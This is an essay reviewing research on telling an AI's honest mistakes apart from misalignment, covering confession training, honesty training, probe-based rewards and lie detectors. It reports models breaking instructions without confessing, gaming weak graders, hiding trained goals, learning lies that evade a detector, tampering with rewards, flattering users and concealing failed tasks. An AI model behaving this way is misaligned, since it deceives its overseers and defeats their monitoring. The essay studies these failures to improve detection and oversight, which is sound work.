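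Abstention training addresses what a model does when it lacks a fact, but it can also make the model refuse questions it had been answering correctly, as the Llama-3-8B figures show. It can therefore reduce invention without improving the model's judgement about when to say "I don't know".

### Training models to admit failures

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to make misbehaviour visible. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking has answered, a system message asks for a second output, the confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model can gain by admitting that it broke a rule.

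In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that its counts might not be exact, but it still marked each sentence with the required word count. It then wrote in its confession that the letter did not meet the requirement.

On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in half of all cases, it failed to confess in about 9% of the cases where it misbehaved.

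OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader that the model could fool. The model's answers got worse as their scores rose, but its confessions became more accurate even though the same grader scored them. OpenAI thinks this happened because an honest account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one. The experiments were small, and OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept that reveals bad behaviour but does not prevent it.

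Confessions may help developers decide whether to file a fault as misalignment or a mistake. According to OpenAI, almost all failures to confess came from real confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't recognise its mistake. A missing confession is therefore some evidence of a mistake. But an accurate confession shows only that the model could identify the fault after writing the answer, not that it noticed the fault while writing.

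In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to change the answers themselves. They assembled five settings in which Claude models gave false answers or concealed something. In one, a model gave wrong answers when the prompt implied that the user meant harm. In another, the researchers had trained a model to hide a goal. They then used data unrelated to the five settings to train models to respond honestly to prompts that encouraged deception. The average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52%, and prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%.

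This result helps separate ignorance from other causes of falsehoods. The training data contained no answers to the test questions, so the models could not have become more truthful by learning the facts. If training that adds no relevant facts removes a falsehood, the model probably already had the means to avoid it.

Honesty training can also carry over from ordinary errors to concealment. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models then admitted to hidden misaligned objectives. A developer who filed the factual errors as mistakes might never have tried that training on concealment. The paper warns that honesty training could in theory make a model worse at its ordinary tasks, because it changes the weights the model uses for them. Its own method keeps an honest persona in an add-on that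 developers switch off during normal use.

### Rewarding the internal signal

If a probe can detect that a claim is probably invented, developers could use its output as a training reward. But the model may learn to satisfy the probe without becoming more truthful. DeepMind advises caution about training on a monitor because the model could learn to hide the bad behaviour rather than stop it.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried this with Gemma-3-12B. One probe located checkable claims in the model's answers, and another estimated whether each claim was invented. When a claim looked invented, the model kept, retracted or corrected it. Further probes scored each retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning rewarded the ones that scored well. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, produced the labels used to train the probes.

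The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of those 58 points, 35 came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer, which made the rest more careful, and 13 came from resolving the flagged claims themselves. Only 10 came from the trained model inventing less without help. It made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't become vaguer. The probes also cost about a ninetieth as much as having Gemini check each correction. But the evaluation used much the same Gemini set-up, so a consistent error by Gemini could affect both the training and the score.

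Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model to stop the model in training from learning to evade them. Training could change the text the model wrote, but not how the frozen copy represented that text. The probes still worked about as well on the trained model's own activations, which suggests that training did not hide the signal.

Running the lie detector on a frozen copy of the model isn't always enough. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B using a lie detector that read the original model's activations. They built 65,000 conversations in which the assistant's prompt contained an awkward fact, such as an app recommending adult content to children, and paired a truthful reply with a deceptive one. A simulated rater scored an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a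 detected lie at −1.

If the detector catches a share $d$ of all lies and the model can't predict which ones, the average value of a lie is

$$2(1-d) - d = 2 - 3d$$

This is greater than 1, the value of the truth, only when $d$ is below one third. A detector that catches half of the lies should therefore make lying a bad strategy. But when the model was trained with feedback on its own replies, it lied in more than 85% of replies if the detector caught fewer than about three quarters of the lies. It had learned to write lies that the detector missed. With a detector that caught 95%, it lied in 8% of replies.

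Direct preference optimisation, which trains on replies that already exist, kept lying below 25% at realistic detection rates because the model had less opportunity to discover which lies would get past the detector. Penalising the model for moving far from an honest starting model also helped. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, limited exploration, a strong version of this penalty and a separate monitor not used in training.

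Cundy and Gleave rewarded an undetected lie more than the truth, just as a user may prefer a flattering reply to a true one. Prasad and colleagues gave a bad correction no such advantage. Rewarding a probe signal therefore looks safer for reducing invented facts than for reducing sycophancy, because the same training may also reward sycophancy. However, Cundy and Gleave report that Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by using a probe to help choose among several candidate replies. Training without the probe may carry less risk. Pandey's anti-sycophancy training, for example, left the internal signal nearly unchanged.

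### Whether lie detectors can do the filing

To file a harm as misalignment on the narrow reading, a developer needs to know what the model registered in a particular reply. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) distinguishes two hopes for lie detectors. The "weak hope" is that detectors can contribute to a wider set of auditing tools. The "strong hope" is that they can support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, for example a probability of at least 95% that a model does not believe it has a particular goal. The narrow reading requires detectors that come close to fulfilling the strong hope, while the weak hope is enough for a monitor that chooses replies for human review.

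Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The detectors were a judge that read the model's reasoning, a classifier based on the model's answers to follow-up questions, and two activation probes. When a prompt induced the lie, all four worked better on more capable models.

They then tested 13 models that they had trained to hide a behaviour. One type invented citations on AI safety questions and denied it when asked. The researchers checked in the models' reasoning that the models held the beliefs they denied. On these models, the median accuracy of the three detectors that didn't read the reasoning fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. The judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were visible there.

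This selection is hard to avoid. To test a lie detector, researchers need models that they know are lying, but showing that a model is lying requires some form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. After they also corrected an error in the code for a well-known probe, its reported detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate fell from at least 96% to 73%.

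More training doesn't solve the problem. Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma models to answer whether they had lied. The models' score rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but was only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 without that training. Asking "did the AI in this conversation lie?" worked better than asking "did you lie?", perhaps because a model playing a role avoids breaking character.

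Asking the model also worked well in other studies. In the Anthropic settings, Wang and colleagues got an average score of 0.82 by asking a model to classify its own statements, and 0.88 with their best method. Truth probes did worse. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) also found that censored models classified their own answers well when asked, although probes were faster and took less compute.

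Sycophancy is especially hard to label. Hopkins and colleagues found that adding a user's opinion sometimes changes a model's answer at random, in either direction, so a changed answer doesn't prove sycophancy. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels, it often judged that sycophantic replies were not lies. The researchers suggest that a model with low confidence may simply follow the question's framing. A detector trained on such cases may learn to recognise agreement, which developers could measure without one.

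These methods can help a developer find replies worth investigating. None is reliable enough to show that the model knew in a single case, such as one reply about Sydney or one invented decision.

### What a wrong label costs

DeepMind lists sycophancy under misalignment, but a developer who finds no evidence that the model acted knowingly might call it a mistake. The developer would then naturally wait for a more capable model or give the current one more information, which could leave the cause in place. DeepMind's explanation is that raters rewarded replies that matched their views, and that some part of the model lets the user's opinion influence its evaluation. A larger model trained on the same ratings might detect the user's opinion more accurately and flatter more effectively.

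The mistake label can also end an investigation too early. OpenAI could have treated its April 2025 update as a faulty release, restored the old model and stopped there. Its promise to test for sycophancy before later launches mattered because the pressures that produced the update remained. DeepMind also cites Denison and colleagues' finding that models trained on opportunities for minor exploits, including sycophancy, occasionally went on to tamper with their own reward. A developer who files sycophancy as a mistake has less reason to check for reward tampering.

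The opposite error is to treat every hallucination as misalignment. Developers would then spend much of their expensive oversight on gaps in knowledge that oversight can't fill. Two copies of a model can debate a stranger's birthday, but if neither has learned it, the debate can show only that they should decline to answer. A search tool would be cheaper and might find the date.

Calling every invention misalignment would also make the dangerous cases harder to find. Suppose, for illustration, that a service produces 20,000 replies a day that contain an invented detail and 10 that deliberately hide a failed task. If the service labels all of them misalignment and reviewers read 200 of them at random each day, they will see a case of concealment about once every ten days. The public might also come to think "misaligned" just means "inaccurate".

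How much either error matters depends on how strictly a developer follows the label. DeepMind allows a harm to belong to several areas and expects developers to combine remedies from each, so they can respond to an invented citation with both a lookup and honesty training. But a company with a limited budget, or one whose incident form has only one box, will tend to choose one remedy.

### Choosing remedies by cause

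A developer could skip the label and ask what produced the harm. The tests below don't require a verdict on whether the model knew.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | It fails on the neutral question too, and its answers vary between attempts | Search, lookup or abstention training |
| A user's opinion displaced a fact the model can give | It answers the neutral question correctly | Train on examples in which users are sometimes right and sometimes wrong |
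| A reward favoured pleasing or finished-looking answers | The fault grows between saved copies of the model as that training proceeds | Change the reward, the raters or what they can see |
| Scoring made guessing worthwhile | Wrong answers fall when the prompt states a penalty | Add penalties to the tests that guide development |
| The software removed part of the record | The false report disappears when an investigator restores the record | Keep full logs and mark any cuts |
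| The model hid a failure it had acknowledged | Its reasoning admits the failure and its report does not | Check reports against logs, restrict access and reward admissions |

The approach directs effort to things developers can change and allows different remedies for the same sentence. Nobody has to decide whether a model that agreed with a user about Sydney believed the user was wrong.

Causes can be hard to establish, though, and several may operate at once. For example, it is still unclear how much the thumbs-up signal, memory and the system message each contributed to the GPT-4o update's sycophancy. When harm is spreading, a developer can't wait for a full diagnosis. But some emergency remedies, such as restoring an earlier version of the model, don't depend on the diagnosis or the label.

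A more serious objection is that deliberate concealment differs from the other causes because it could defeat most of the tests in the table, which depend on a model's answers or reasoning. Developers would have to treat the answers and reasoning of a model that hides its failures as suspect, and DeepMind's untrusted-employee precautions would be justified even before anyone had found a serious harm. This is the best reason to keep a category for knowing falsehood.

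Even here, whether the model knew may not matter in practice. Training rewarded Cundy and Gleave's models for lies that a detector missed, so they learned to produce such lies. The study doesn't show whether the models represented the detector, but a developer who relied on the detector would have been misled either way. The developer needed extra precautions because the models' replies had adapted to the detector. A developer can test for that with a second detector that the training never used.
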